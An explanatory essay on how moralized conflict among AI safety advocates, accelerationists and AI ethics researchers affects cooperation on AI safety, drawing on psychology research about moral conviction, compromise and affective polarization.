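# How moralized factional conflict over AI risk affects cooperation on safety

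## Who are the factions, and what would cooperation require of them?

People who build, study or campaign about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its dangers are real and what to do about them. Many also accuse one another of doing wrong, not just of being mistaken. The question is whether this moral conflict makes it harder for them to do research together, pass laws and agree on safety measures.

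Three loose groups have done most of the arguing. Safety advocates prioritize preventing catastrophe from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. The worst outcomes they consider are human extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and they call the risk of either one existential risk. Häggström (2024) lays out their reasoning in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. People can build a machine that far exceeds them in the abilities that matter for taking over the world, and someone may do so fairly soon. Unless its makers ensure that its goals match human ones, it may develop other goals and put them ahead of human welfare. Häggström, a mathematician who leans towards this camp, wrote that nobody had yet presented a convincing plan for ensuring that the goals match.

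Many AI safety advocates, and much of their money, come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. One funder from that movement, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $530 million into AI safety since 2016, according to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*. Safety advocates differ widely in what they ask for. Those who spent money on the 2026 US elections want binding rules now for the companies building the most advanced AI, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026), a field guide to American AI politics. Others, such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, want AI development shut down.

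Accelerationists hold that faster AI development does more good than harm, and they oppose slowing it by regulation. In the United States, they want a single federal law to override the states' AI laws. Some call themselves e/acc, short for "effective accelerationism", a movement that grew on Twitter from late 2022. They hope for abundance and rapid scientific advance. According to Justen, they fear that governments will use AI rules to gain Orwellian powers, that large companies will use talk of safety to shut out small ones and open-source developers, and that people will die because a useful discovery came late. This last fear leads to their gravest accusation. A column in Prospect paraphrases the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as arguing that anyone who slows AI has the blood of future generations on their hands.

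The AI ethics community is made up of researchers and advocates who prioritize present harms of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from the ethics and safety fields and found that words about injustice, racial disparity and facial recognition appeared almost only in the ethics papers, as did concern for people who cannot contest a machine's decision about them. This community asks for audits, documentation of data and models, clear liability, and a say for the people the systems affect.

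Ethics researchers' charges against safety advocates are the harshest in the dispute. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects many of them: that safety advocates are a privileged and uniform group who care little about harms to minorities, that they draw money and attention away from people whom AI already hurts, and that their ideas descend from eugenics. Safety advocates answer that ethics researchers dismiss catastrophe with insults instead of arguments. The hostility may not be equal on both sides. Häggström, admittedly a partisan, found that safety advocates hardly ever complained about ethics researchers' work, only about the demand that safety advocates stop talking about extinction.

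Any two of the three groups can side against the third, and a group can change allies from one question to the next while still acting on principle. A 2023 forum post, *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, describes what each pair agrees on. Safety advocates and ethics researchers agree that AI carries serious risks which accelerationists play down. Ethics researchers and accelerationists agree that extinction should not be a big worry now. Accelerationists and safety advocates agree that AI is advancing very fast and that ethics researchers refuse to see it. Häggström found serious proposals for all three alliances. In a much-publicized debate in June 2023, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an ethicist, argued together that AI poses no existential threat.

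### Blurred borders and misleading names

People who classify these groups draw the boundaries differently. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) names "warriors", who are motivated by national security or profit, as its third camp. The forum post of the same year grouped national-security hawks with Timnit Gebru, a leading figure in AI ethics, because they all worry about powerful humans misusing AI. Most of the people making these classifications also have a side. The Schneier essay explicitly expresses agreement with the ethics camp, and Justen discloses working for a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds. Their classifications are good evidence of how participants see one another, but weaker evidence of how many people hold each view.

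Many people fit two groups. One reader of the forum post pointed out that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worries both about extinction and about the power AI gives to a few. The safety camp itself disagrees about Anthropic, an AI company that dissatisfied OpenAI staff founded in 2021. According to Gage, some see the company as a hypocrite and others see it as the best hope.

People from all three groups have worked at AI companies. Gebru studied bias in AI systems at Google until the company fired her in 2020. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to an accelerationist election fund, Gage reports, while other OpenAI employees gave to opposing funds. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but Häggström complains that they then kept racing to build AI.

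By 2026 people outside the three groups had also joined the argument. Right-wing populists in the United States fear for jobs, children and local communities, and they distrust the concentration of power in a small elite, according to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*. They want limits on children's access to chatbots and on data centre construction. Organized labour is divided. Two unions of teachers and academics fund the Guardrails Alliance, a campaign group that tries to make it politically damaging to accept money from the AI industry. The building trades want the construction jobs that data centres bring, and Gage notes that the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, has not got its members to agree on a position.

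These quarrels do not follow party lines closely. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) draws on ratings of every sitting member of Congress, from 1 for an AI sceptic to 5 for an AI booster. The two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and diverged only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. These averages probably hide deep splits inside each party. Most psychological research on political hostility has studied supporters of parties, and an AI faction is not much like a party.

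The factions' usual names, "AI ethics" and "AI safety", make matters worse. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who went to work on AI safety at OpenAI in 2022, had believed until a few months earlier that the two terms meant more or less the same thing. Bristow and colleagues explain why neither name fits. Effective altruism is a position in moral philosophy, so its critics are not the only ones concerned with ethics. Using "safety" to refer only to extinction implies that a biased policing tool doesn't threaten the safety of the person it picks out. The older names, "near-term" and "long-term", don't fit either, because discrimination will be around for a long time and many safety advocates expect the decisive moment within years.

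According to Gage, "safety" now has at least four meanings in American politics. It can mean preventing extinction, preventing discrimination, or protecting children, while to accelerationists it means a pretext for companies that want rules to keep out competitors. Two politicians can therefore both promise AI safety without supporting any of the same laws.

### Four kinds of disagreement

The factions disagree partly about facts. Bristow and colleagues suggest that one source of the conflict is disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety advocates generally think that if development continues, someone will eventually build autonomous systems that nobody can control. Ethics researchers tend to think this is impossible in the foreseeable future, or too unlikely to worry about. Two people who differ only on this have no reason to think badly of each other, and new evidence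 could in principle change either person's mind.

A second disagreement is over priorities, and it can persist even when people agree on the facts. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that the prospect of machines replacing humans as the leading intelligence is a more serious threat than bias, but that bias is happening now and people must confront it urgently. Someone could agree with him about how likely each harm is and still put bias first, because it harms people who are already badly off. Bristow and colleagues trace this disagreement to moral philosophy. They argue that safety research mostly reflects a utilitarian concern for the greatest number, including future people, while ethics research mostly reflects a concern for those who carry the heaviest burdens now. I would not rely too heavily on that explanation.

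 Anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe near zero will rank bias first, whatever their moral philosophy.

People who agree on the facts and priorities can still quarrel over remedies. In November 2026, Hiscott and Hendrycks described such a clash in *AISN #85*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. Some safety advocates want to persuade developers to stop making AI more capable, while others want to keep the developers they consider most responsible in the lead. Both camps fear the same catastrophe, but each camp's plan undercuts the other's.

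The factions also question each other's motives. Accelerationists say that Anthropic calls for regulation in order to hobble its smaller competitors. That is a claim about sincerity, and it could be true even if the regulation were wise. Bristow and colleagues similarly argue that talk of extinction benefits AI companies by making their products sound powerful, whether or not the risk is real. Showing that someone profits from a warning therefore does little to establish whether the warning is correct.

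Not all of this disagreement is necessarily moral. A moral conviction is an attitude, of any strength or content, that its holder sees as based on fundamental right and wrong. Estimating how likely catastrophe is need not involve a moral conviction, but accusing someone of bad faith almost always does. Views on priorities and remedies may or may not be moral. For example, two people might vote against a pause in AI development, one because they think it would not work and the other because they think it would be wrong to keep cures from the sick.

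The kinds also overlap. Bristow and colleagues observe that people's estimates of the danger affect how readily they believe that those who warn of it are acting in good faith. To someone who finds the danger absurd, a hidden motive seems a likelier explanation for a warning than sincerity. Such suspicion can increase affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of the people in the opposing group, as distinct from disagreement with their views.

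### What each form of cooperation demands

Cooperation on safety can mean joint research, a shared campaign for a law, a common standard, or agreed restraint, so long as it lowers risks from AI. Each form requires very different things of people who disagree.

Writing a paper together probably requires the least of the factions. Co-authors have to agree on a problem and on what would count as evidence about it, but not on which risk matters most. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found suitable problems in both fields: AI systems whose workings nobody can explain, misleading benchmarks, poor documentation of training data, and weak governance. Papers that combine the fields often apply an ethicist's question to a technique from safety research. For example, they might examine whose preferences are used when a model is trained on a learned measure of what people prefer. These shared topics show that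 joint work is possible, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave it to sociologists and anthropologists to study whether the two communities would want it.

Groups can back the same bill for different reasons, but they must agree on the remedy, down to the wording. American child-safety campaigners share the goal of making AI and technology companies answer for harm to children, but Gage describes a split over the remedy. Groups such as Fairplay and Encode want companies to check users' ages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, regards age checks as an identity checkpoint on the internet.

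A joint campaign also means appearing in public with people their own side distrusts. Humans First, a conservative group with roots in the Tea Party movement, organized protests against data centres in the summer of 2026, and liberals turned up with anti-Trump signs. According to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), conservative outlets disavowed the group, and critics accused it of being a left-aligned front.

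To agree on a common standard, the parties must settle what to measure and who measures it, and accept a document that omits some of what they care about. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers mostly see governance as a way to assign liability, while safety researchers see it as a way to make systems technically reliable. A test of AI models could cover both unfair results and dangerous abilities, but someone has to decide how much each counts. Accelerationists would first have to accept a common rule at all, and they would want proof that small companies could afford to comply. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe standards meetings that only resemble cooperation, because each group states its own priorities and nobody addresses the conflicts between them.

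Restraint among rival developers is the most demanding form of cooperation. A company that holds back a profitable system loses money and competitive position at once, but gains safety only if its competitors hold back too, so it must either trust them or be able to check what they are doing. Governments face the same problem on a larger scale, and Justen notes that people in Washington invoke the need to "beat China" to support contradictory policies. Doubt about motives is especially damaging here, because a rival who thinks the call for restraint is a ploy has a strong reason to speed up. Reliable inspection could make up for some of the missing trust.

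## Why do moral convictions make compromise harder?

Cooperation on safety requires somebody to accept less than they wanted. Psychologists and political scientists have found that people are less willing to compromise over attitudes they hold as moral convictions than over attitudes that are strong in other ways. Almost all the evidence comes from disputes much older than the one over AI, such as those over abortion, pensions and Jerusalem, and very little comes from professional negotiators.

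### Preference, convention and moral imperative

In *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) describe the domain theory of attitudes, which divides attitudes into preferences, conventions and moral imperatives. A preference is a matter of taste, and people easily tolerate others whose tastes differ. A convention is a rule that a group or an authority maintains so that its members can coordinate. For example, Americans think driving on the left is wrong in the United States but not in Britain. Moral convictions belong to the domain of moral imperatives, which seem to their holders to be true everywhere, regardless of the law or what other people think.

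People whose preferences differ can meet halfway or take turns. If they differ over a convention, whoever has the authority can settle it, and most people will accept the decision. Neither method works well on a moral imperative, because someone who thinks a practice is wrong will usually think that half as much of it is still wrong and that no official can make it right.

Whether people see an issue as moral varies from person to person and can change over time. Some people hold their view of abortion as a moral conviction, while others hold it as a preference. Smoking was once a matter of taste, but over some fifty or sixty years many people came to see it as a moral matter. Skitka and other researchers therefore ask people whether an issue is moral to them instead of deciding in advance. In a typical survey, people rate how far their feelings about an issue are "connected to your core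 moral beliefs or convictions" and "based on fundamental questions of right and wrong", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). This relies on people being able to tell which of their attitudes are moral. They are often bad at explaining why an attitude is moral, but Skitka and colleagues argue that they have little trouble recognizing that it is, and even children a little over three can tell moral rules from conventional ones.

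*No Compromise* (Ryan, 2014), a political science dissertation, distinguishes moral conviction from three other kinds of strong feeling that are easily confused with it. Extremity is how far an attitude lies from neutral, importance is how much a person cares about the issue, and personal relevance is how much the outcome affects that person. Someone can loathe Brussels sprouts without feeling contempt for people who eat them, but might feel contempt for a person who cleans a bathroom with the national flag. In the AI dispute, an engineer might be certain that a proposed safety test is useless, and care a great deal about it, without thinking that its designers are doing anything wrong.

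Skitka and colleagues report evidence that people experience moral convictions as something like facts. One analysis pooled three studies covering 21 issues, including gun control, immigration and capital punishment. Moral conviction had a correlation of 0.50 with thinking one's position objectively true and 0.44 with thinking it valid for all times and places. Conviction accounts for about a quarter of the variation in perceived objectivity and about a fifth of the variation in perceived universality. These relationships are strong for attitude research, but many people could still hold a moral conviction and accept that others might reasonably disagree.

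### When a fair procedure is not enough

Groups that can't agree on an outcome can sometimes agree on a procedure, such as a vote, a court or a standards committee, and then accept the result. People are generally more willing to accept a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair. Moral conviction seems to weaken this effect.

Skitka and colleagues describe several experiments, including one in which a group had to divide a donation to a charity whose aims either matched or contradicted each participant's position on abortion. The researchers gave only some participants a say in the decision. Participants thought it fairer to have a say. But those with strong moral convictions about abortion judged the fairness of the decision itself only by the charity's aims, whether or not they had a say.

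In a more extreme experiment, participants judged the death of a criminal defendant whom they believed to be clearly guilty, clearly innocent, or of uncertain guilt. Half of them learned that the state had executed the defendant after a fair trial, and half that a vigilante had killed the defendant before the trial began. Participants who were sure of guilt thought the death equally fair in both cases, and those who were sure of innocence thought it equally unfair. Whether there had been a trial affected the judgments only of participants who were unsure of the defendant's guilt.

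Studies of real court decisions found similar results. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the US Supreme Court upheld states' power to legalize physician-assisted suicide. Opponents with strong moral convictions considered the decision unfair and not binding, while supporters with strong convictions considered it fair and binding, regardless of how legitimate they had thought the Court was beforehand. Researchers later repeated the study with the Court's ruling on same-sex marriage.

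Most of these studies measured opinions about an outcome, and people can obey a decision they think is unfair. In one experiment that measured behaviour, Mullen and Nadler showed participants legal decisions that agreed or conflicted with their moral convictions, then gave them a questionnaire and a pen and asked for both back. Participants who had read about a decision that conflicted with their convictions were more likely to steal the pen. Stealing a pen is far less serious than sabotaging a law, but if AI factions react like these participants, giving an accelerationist or an ethics researcher a seat on a standards committee might improve their opinion of the committee without making them accept a standard they think is wrong.

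### Bargains, candidates and money

Ryan directly tested the link between moral conviction and compromise in four studies of Americans. The first, a nationally representative survey of 1,314 people from February 2012, examined compromise in the abstract. Respondents chose the most and least important of ten political issues and rated their moral conviction on both, and on a third issue picked at random. Their average rating measured their general tendency to moralize politics. They were also asked whether they would prefer a president who "compromises to get things done" or one who sticks to principles regardless, and the same about a member of Congress.

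People who moralized more were less likely to favor politicians who compromise. Ryan's estimates imply that, for someone who would otherwise be equally likely to choose either politician, going from the lowest to the highest tendency to moralize reduces the chance of choosing the compromiser by about 14 percentage points for a president and 17 for a member of Congress. The result for the president falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Strength of party loyalty had no clear relationship with the answers, but conservatism predicted opposition to compromise more strongly than moralizing did.

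Many people support compromise in general but dislike actual compromises, so Ryan next asked 217 undergraduates and 472 online workers about specific bargains. The issues were Social Security (the US public pension), collective bargaining, stem cell research, same-sex marriage and American troops in Afghanistan. Participants gave their views on all five and then, without warning, judged a plausible compromise on each. The Social Security compromise combined somewhat higher taxes with somewhat lower benefits.

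This design let Ryan compare different attitudes held by the same person, so the results can't simply reflect some people being more stubborn than others. Going from no moral conviction to the maximum lowered approval of a compromise, rated from 0 to 100, by about 15 points among the students and 12 among the online workers. Going from a neutral to an extreme attitude lowered it by 19 and 20 points, respectively. Personal relevance had a negligible effect, which is surprising if people mainly bargain to protect their own interests. When some of the participants answered similar questions weeks later, their earlier moral conviction still predicted opposition to compromise, but none of the other measures did.

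The remaining two studies used a new national sample of 1,345 people in 2013 and concerned only Social Security. Respondents read about two candidates for Congress who both agreed with them, but one was willing to negotiate on one policy. Going from no moral conviction to the maximum shifted preference away from the negotiator by about 11 points out of 100. Personal relevance again made no clear difference. Neither did importance, although it had predicted opposition to compromise in the study of specific bargains, clearly among the students and less clearly among the online workers. Advocacy groups depend on supporters much as candidates depend on voters, so an AI campaigner who wants to make a deal may also risk losing support.

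Finally, Ryan offered these respondents up to $4, which they could take only if a group on the other side of the issue also received a donation. The donation would go to the Tea Party Patriots, a conservative group, if the respondent opposed benefit cuts, and to the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, a left-wing group, if the respondent favoured them. For neutral respondents, Ryan chose between the two groups at random.

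| Respondent gets / opposing group gets | Tea Party version | Progressive version |
|---|---|---|
| $0 / $0 | 65.4% | 44.0% |
| $1 / $0.50 | 5.1% | 9.8% |
| $2 / $2 | 6.6% | 10.6% |
| $3 / $3.50 | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| $4 / $5 | 21.0% | 32.2% |

The most common choice in both versions was to take nothing. People with stronger moral convictions accepted less money, but this is the weakest of the four results, with p-values ranging from 0.05 to 0.08 depending on Ryan's other controls. Someone could also reasonably give up $4 to keep $5 from an organization they think is harmful, without being averse to compromise itself.

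In *Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations*, Delton, DeScioli and Ryan (2020) ran three experiments in which participants bargained with one another for real payoffs, using economic games adapted to political policies. In the ultimatum game, a standard game of this sort, one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing, so a player who demands too much risks losing everything. Participants with stronger moral convictions bargained more aggressively. According to Skitka and colleagues, these participants were also less likely to compromise with someone they believed disagreed with them. The experiments were closer to a real negotiation than a survey question is, though the players had no colleagues to answer to and no long relationship to protect.

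### Offers that backfire

In ordinary bargaining, a better offer can often persuade a reluctant party to concede. Research on sacred values, which some authors call protected values, suggests that a better offer can also make things worse. People treat a value as sacred when they refuse to trade it for any amount of money or other ordinary goods. *The Problem with Morality* (Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) explains that sacred values and moral convictions are very similar ideas that researchers measure differently. Researchers measure moral conviction by asking people how moral an attitude is, and they identify sacred values by looking for an absolute refusal to trade or for outrage when someone else proposes a trade.

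Even considering such a trade can cause offence. In one experiment that Kovacheff and colleagues describe, participants read about a man who had to choose whether to spend $100,000 on saving a child's life or on hospital improvements. He chose to save the child, but participants still wanted to punish him for having considered the alternative.

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested the idea in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the occupied territories, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises they were asked about, but only some, whom the researchers call moral absolutists, refused to trade however great the benefit to their people. Moral absolutists made up 46%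 of the settlers on the question of giving up land, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The basic version required only a painful concession. In one deal for students, for instance, Palestinians would give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. Another version added a material benefit, with Israel paying every Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years. In the symbolic version, Israel would instead formally declare that it was giving up what it believed was its sacred right to the West Bank. The settlers' deals worked in the same way, with the United States offering as much as $1 billion a year for a hundred years.

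As an economist would expect, participants who were not absolutists opposed the deal less when it included a material benefit. Among the absolutists, the benefit increased both anger and support for violent opposition.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect, roughly halving the odds that absolutist students would express intense anger and disgust and cutting the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by about three quarters. The researchers had designed these concessions to add nothing practical to the deal, and participants did not think them more likely to bring a lasting peace. Participants apparently cared that the adversary was also giving up something sacred.

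The backfire effect does not depend on religion. In a passage reproduced in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Atran reports finding the effect for Iran's right to nuclear capability, a value that at first had no religious content. A dispute over who may build a technology can evidently take on the same character as a dispute over holy ground.

Suppose that factions A and B can pass an AI bill only if both support it. The bill is worth 4 to A and 3 to B, but A would have to concede a point of principle, which it counts as a moral loss of 5. A refuses because it would end up with 4 − 5 = −1, even though the two factions together would have gained 4 + 3 − 5 = 2.

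B could try to save the deal with a side payment worth 2, perhaps funding for A's favourite research. A would then have 4 + 2 − 5 = +1 and B would still have 3 − 2 = +1. But suppose A's members see the payment as a bribe, and the insult adds 3 to their moral cost. A now gets 4 + 2 − 8 = −2, which is worse than before B offered anything. B can't fix this by paying more, because it would have to offer more than 4 and the bill is worth only 3 to it.

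A symbolic concession might do better. If B publicly admitted that it had been wrong to mock A's concerns, and this lowered the weight of A's moral objection from 5 to 3, A would get 4 − 3 = +1 without any payment. A moral conviction need not prevent a deal, since A would also have signed if its objection had weighed 3 from the start.

The example oversimplifies by treating a moral objection as a number that enough benefit can outweigh. The settlers who ruled out any trade would say that no number could represent theirs. But they can't have been entirely right about themselves, since a symbolic concession made many of them less opposed. It is also a guess that admitting past mockery would affect AI factions the way an apology or a renounced claim affected people in these experiments.

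### How far the evidence reaches

*No Compromise* (Ryan, 2017) concludes that moralized attitudes "lead citizens to oppose compromises". The evidence that these attitudes cause the opposition is weaker than the evidence that the two go together, because none of these studies randomly gave people a moral conviction and then offered them a deal. Some people may dislike a compromise first and call their objection moral afterwards to avoid seeming stubborn. Ryan's comparisons within the same person and the follow-up weeks later make this less likely, but don't rule it out.

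The Israeli–Palestinian experiments are stronger on one point. Ginges and colleagues assigned the deals at random, so it was the material benefit itself that made the absolutists angrier. But the researchers couldn't assign anyone to be an absolutist, and absolutists may differ from other participants in other ways that affect how they react to money.

Applying these results to AI requires a further inference, because lobbyists, officials, researchers and company staff negotiate most laws and safety standards. They might be more flexible than the public, since people who knew more about politics were more favourable to compromise in Ryan's national survey. But people often join a campaign because they see its cause as a moral issue, which might make these negotiators less flexible.

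In interviews, some leaders have asked for something symbolic before they would bargain, much like the absolutists in the surveys. Ginges and colleagues quote Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, who would deal with Hamas once it recognized Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state, and Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, who wanted an Israeli apology for 1948 before negotiating over refugees' return. But in an interview in *What Sustains Wars*, Ramadan Shallah, the head of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, ruled out ever accepting Israel's existence. A handful of quotations can't show how leaders in general behave.

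Some evidence suggests that moral conflict leaves more room for agreement than the sacred-value experiments imply. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* examined 256 possible peace deals using representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians. Both publics preferred 55 of the deals, about a fifth, to the status quo. The most popular deals brought practical improvements to daily life, such as freedom of movement and access to holy sites for everyone. This is consistent with the finding that offering cash can backfire, because freedom of movement is not a payment for giving up a sacred claim. However, a deal that is popular on average can still be intolerable to a committed minority, who can wreck it.

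People can also balance their own competing moral values. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* gave participants a series of dilemmas that set a moral rule against better consequences. At least once, 71% of participants chose an intermediate solution, and most of them did so repeatedly, which makes accidental clicks an unlikely explanation. Conceding to an opponent may still be harder than compromising between one's own principles.

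Self-interest sometimes weakens convictions too. Skitka and colleagues see hints of this in *The Interaction of Economic Rewards and Moral Convictions in Predicting Attitudes* (Bastian, Zhang and Moffat, 2015), which looks at the use of natural resources. This could matter a good deal in AI, where many of the people arguing about safety earn their living from the technology.

None of these studies concerned AI. People have had generations to form identities and organizations around each side of the disputes over abortion and Jerusalem. Attitudes to AI are newer and may be easier to change. But Ryan found the same pattern for Social Security, which looks like a dry question of taxes and benefits, so some people refuse to bargain even over subjects that don't seem sacred.

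If members of a faction in the AI risk debate hold their position as a moral conviction, they will probably be somewhat harder to bargain with than equally extreme opponents who don't, and offering them money or influence could offend some of them. Ryan's estimates of 11 to 15 points on a 100-point scale suggest a moderate obstacle and give no reason to think agreement is impossible.

### What turns an attitude into a moral conviction

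If moral conviction makes bargaining harder, it matters how people come to have one. They may discover that something causes harm, or they may have a strong emotional reaction to it. *Attitude moralization* (Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt, 2018) reviewed two experiments and a field study and found that the results fitted poorly with theories centred on intuition and perceived harm.

In an experiment that Skitka and colleagues describe in their later review, researchers showed people pictures and then measured their moral conviction about abortion. Some people saw aborted fetuses, others saw unrelated unpleasant images, such as overflowing toilets or people harming animals, and a control group saw office furniture. Some pictures were flashed too quickly for anyone to recognize them. Moral conviction rose only among people who saw the fetuses and knew what they had seen, so neither unrelated disgust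 nor an unconscious reaction was enough to raise it. In a follow-up study, disgust accounted for the effect, while anger and judgements about harm did not.

Research on the 2012 US presidential election found that emotions predicted later changes in moral conviction more reliably than perceived harms did. It also found that people with stronger moral convictions about the candidates early in the campaign later felt more hostile to the candidate they opposed and expected that candidate's victory to do more harm. If something similar happens with AI, people's moral convictions may partly shape their estimates of the danger, rather than the reverse, and new evidence about the danger would then do less to settle the dispute.

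Perceived harm did play a part in studies of eating meat. Feinberg and colleagues followed students through a course that emphasized animal welfare, and showed other participants videos of animals suffering during meat production. People came to moralize meat-eating because they felt more disgust and guilt, recognized its harm more clearly, and realized it conflicted with something they already believed, such as that killing is wrong. Some participants reacted against the message and moralized the issue less.

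Skitka and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the attitudes started in different domains. Most Americans treat eating meat as a matter of taste or habit, so they need information and thought to recognize that it could be a moral question. Most already know that abortion is a moral question for many people, so one shocking image can strengthen a weak conviction. This explanation is a hypothesis for others to test, and researchers know even less about how convictions weaken.

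If this holds for AI, someone who thinks of a chatbot as a handy gadget would need a fair amount of persuasion to see it as a moral matter. Someone who has already heard people call AI unjust or reckless might need only one vivid story, such as one about a teenager's death or a wrongful arrest. Accelerationists could produce the same effect with a story about a patient who died waiting for a drug that AI might have found sooner.

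## How does disagreement turn into dislike of the other side?

Moral convictions make people less willing to compromise. They may also make people dislike and distrust those who disagree, and that distrust may stop them from working together even on problems where they agree. Hobolt, Leeper and Tilley (2020) point out in *Divided by the Vote* that this dislike, called affective polarization, need not involve extreme disagreement about policy. For instance, safety advocates quarrel over Anthropic even though they fear the same catastrophe.

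Hobolt and colleagues use social identity theory, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel developed in the 1970s, to explain how dislike arises. People sort others into "us" and "them", adopt their own group's identity, and see their group as better than the other. Belonging to a group gives them pride and self-esteem, and looking down on the other group adds to both. An ethics researcher who has come to see safety advocates as "them" may resist a sound proposal because of who made it. Arguments over policy can start or speed up this process. *Beyond observational relationships* found, in an experiment in ten Western countries, that policy disputes cause affective polarization between supporters of different parties.

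### How researchers measure dislike

A standard measure of this dislike is the feeling thermometer. Respondents rate how they feel about each group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers subtract the opposing group's rating from that of the respondent's own group. In an example from the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?*, someone who gives their own party 90 and the opposing party 10 has a score of 80. People with the same score can feel differently about their opponents. A person who gives 95 and 45 and a person who gives 50 and 0 both score 50, but the first is lukewarm towards opponents and the second detests them.

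A party's polarization score is its members' average rating of their own side minus their average rating of the other side, so both ratings must come from the same people. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Election 2024 Report*, Democrats rated other Democrats at 75.9 on average after the 2024 US election, while Republicans rated Democrats at 30.3. The 45.6-point difference shows how differently the two parties feel about Democrats. The Democrats' polarization score would be 75.9 minus their own rating of Republicans.

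People don't always act on their feelings, so researchers also ask about social distance, such as whether respondents would be happy to have an opponent as a neighbour or an in-law. Others have people play games for real money. In a trust game, one player receives money and decides how much to send to a second player. The experimenter triples that amount, and the second player decides how much to give back. If the first player sends $4, the second gets $12 and can return $6, which leaves both better off. A first player who expects nothing back will send nothing, and neither gains.

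### Why moral disagreement divides people more

*Varieties of Values* (Jung and Clifford, 2024) tested whether a disagreement causes more dislike when people see it as moral. The study surveyed 863 Americans about 21 values, including care, fairness, tradition, limited government and personal achievement. Each respondent read six statements, such as "It is important to me to never act unfairly". For each statement, they rated how much they agreed with it and how closely their answer was connected to their beliefs about right and wrong.

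The respondents then rated imaginary people in a conjoint experiment, where researchers vary the traits in each profile at random. Each profile gave a person's age, gender, ethnicity, party, religion, job, education and hobby, and whether the person agreed with one of the statements the respondent had just rated. Because the traits varied independently, Jung and Clifford could estimate the effect of each one. Disagreeing with the respondent about a value lowered a person's overall rating by 11 points on a 100-point scale, while belonging to the opposing party instead of the respondent's own lowered it by 9.

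The effect of disagreement depended on how moral the respondent considered the value. The table shows how much disagreement lowered each rating, in points out of 100.

| What respondents rated | Lowest moral conviction | Highest moral conviction |
|---|---|---|
| How positive they felt about the person | 9 | 16 |
| How happy they would be to have the person as a neighbour | 5 | 15 |
| How comfortable they would be with the person looking after their house | 3 | 13 |

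Jung and Clifford found that disagreeing with someone about a value made respondents like that person less. It also made them less willing to trust the person with their house, but mostly when they saw the value as moral. This pattern remained after Jung and Clifford accounted for how strongly respondents held their attitudes. The loss of trust matters for cooperation because colleagues who don't much like each other can still work together if each trusts the other to keep an agreement.

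Disagreement lowered a person's rating by 4 to 21 points, depending on the value. The values that respondents moralized most were generally the most divisive, with a correlation of 0.82 across the 21 values. Benevolence, universalism, care and fairness divided people most, while pleasure, achievement and excitement were among the least divisive. Jung and Clifford explain this by arguing that moral values exist to make cooperation possible. A person who rejects fairness is a threat because they might cheat you, unlike a person who has no interest in achievement.

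Ethics researchers often argue from fairness, and safety advocates from concern for everyone's survival, so their dispute involves the kinds of values that divided these respondents most. But they rarely reject each other's values outright. A safety advocate who puts preventing extinction ahead of reducing bias can still care a lot about fairness, whereas the imaginary people in the experiment disagreed with the value itself. A difference in priorities might therefore cause less dislike, unless one side interprets it as indifference, as critics do when they accuse safety advocates of caring little about harms to minorities.

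In *The Moral Roots of Partisan Division*, Garrett and Bankert (2018) found that people who moralize politics in general were more biased in favour of their own party, more hostile to the other party and keener to keep their distance from its supporters. This held in two national samples of Americans, however strongly people identified with a party. Neither study randomly assigned moral conviction, so it remains possible that people who already dislike their opponents start to see the disagreement as moral. But in the research on the 2012 US election, earlier moral conviction predicted later hostility, which suggests that conviction can come first.

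Moral condemnation is only part of political dislike. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* found in three studies that Democrats and Republicans rated each other as more unintelligent than immoral. If AI factions are similar, some of their contempt for each other has little to do with morality. An accelerationist who thinks safety advocates are merely foolish will ignore their advice, but has less reason to suspect them of deception.

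### Overestimating the other side's hostility

The review *The evolving study of political polarization* explains that social psychologists distinguish real differences between groups from exaggerated or imagined ones, and regard the imagined ones as a powerful cause of hostility. People imagine, for example, how the other side feels about them. Psychologists call these beliefs meta-perceptions.

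According to *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict*, groups tend to overestimate how negative another group's attitudes and intentions towards them are. In one study it describes, the vast majority of both Jews and Arabs in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict opposed violence, but each group thought the other was significantly less opposed to it.

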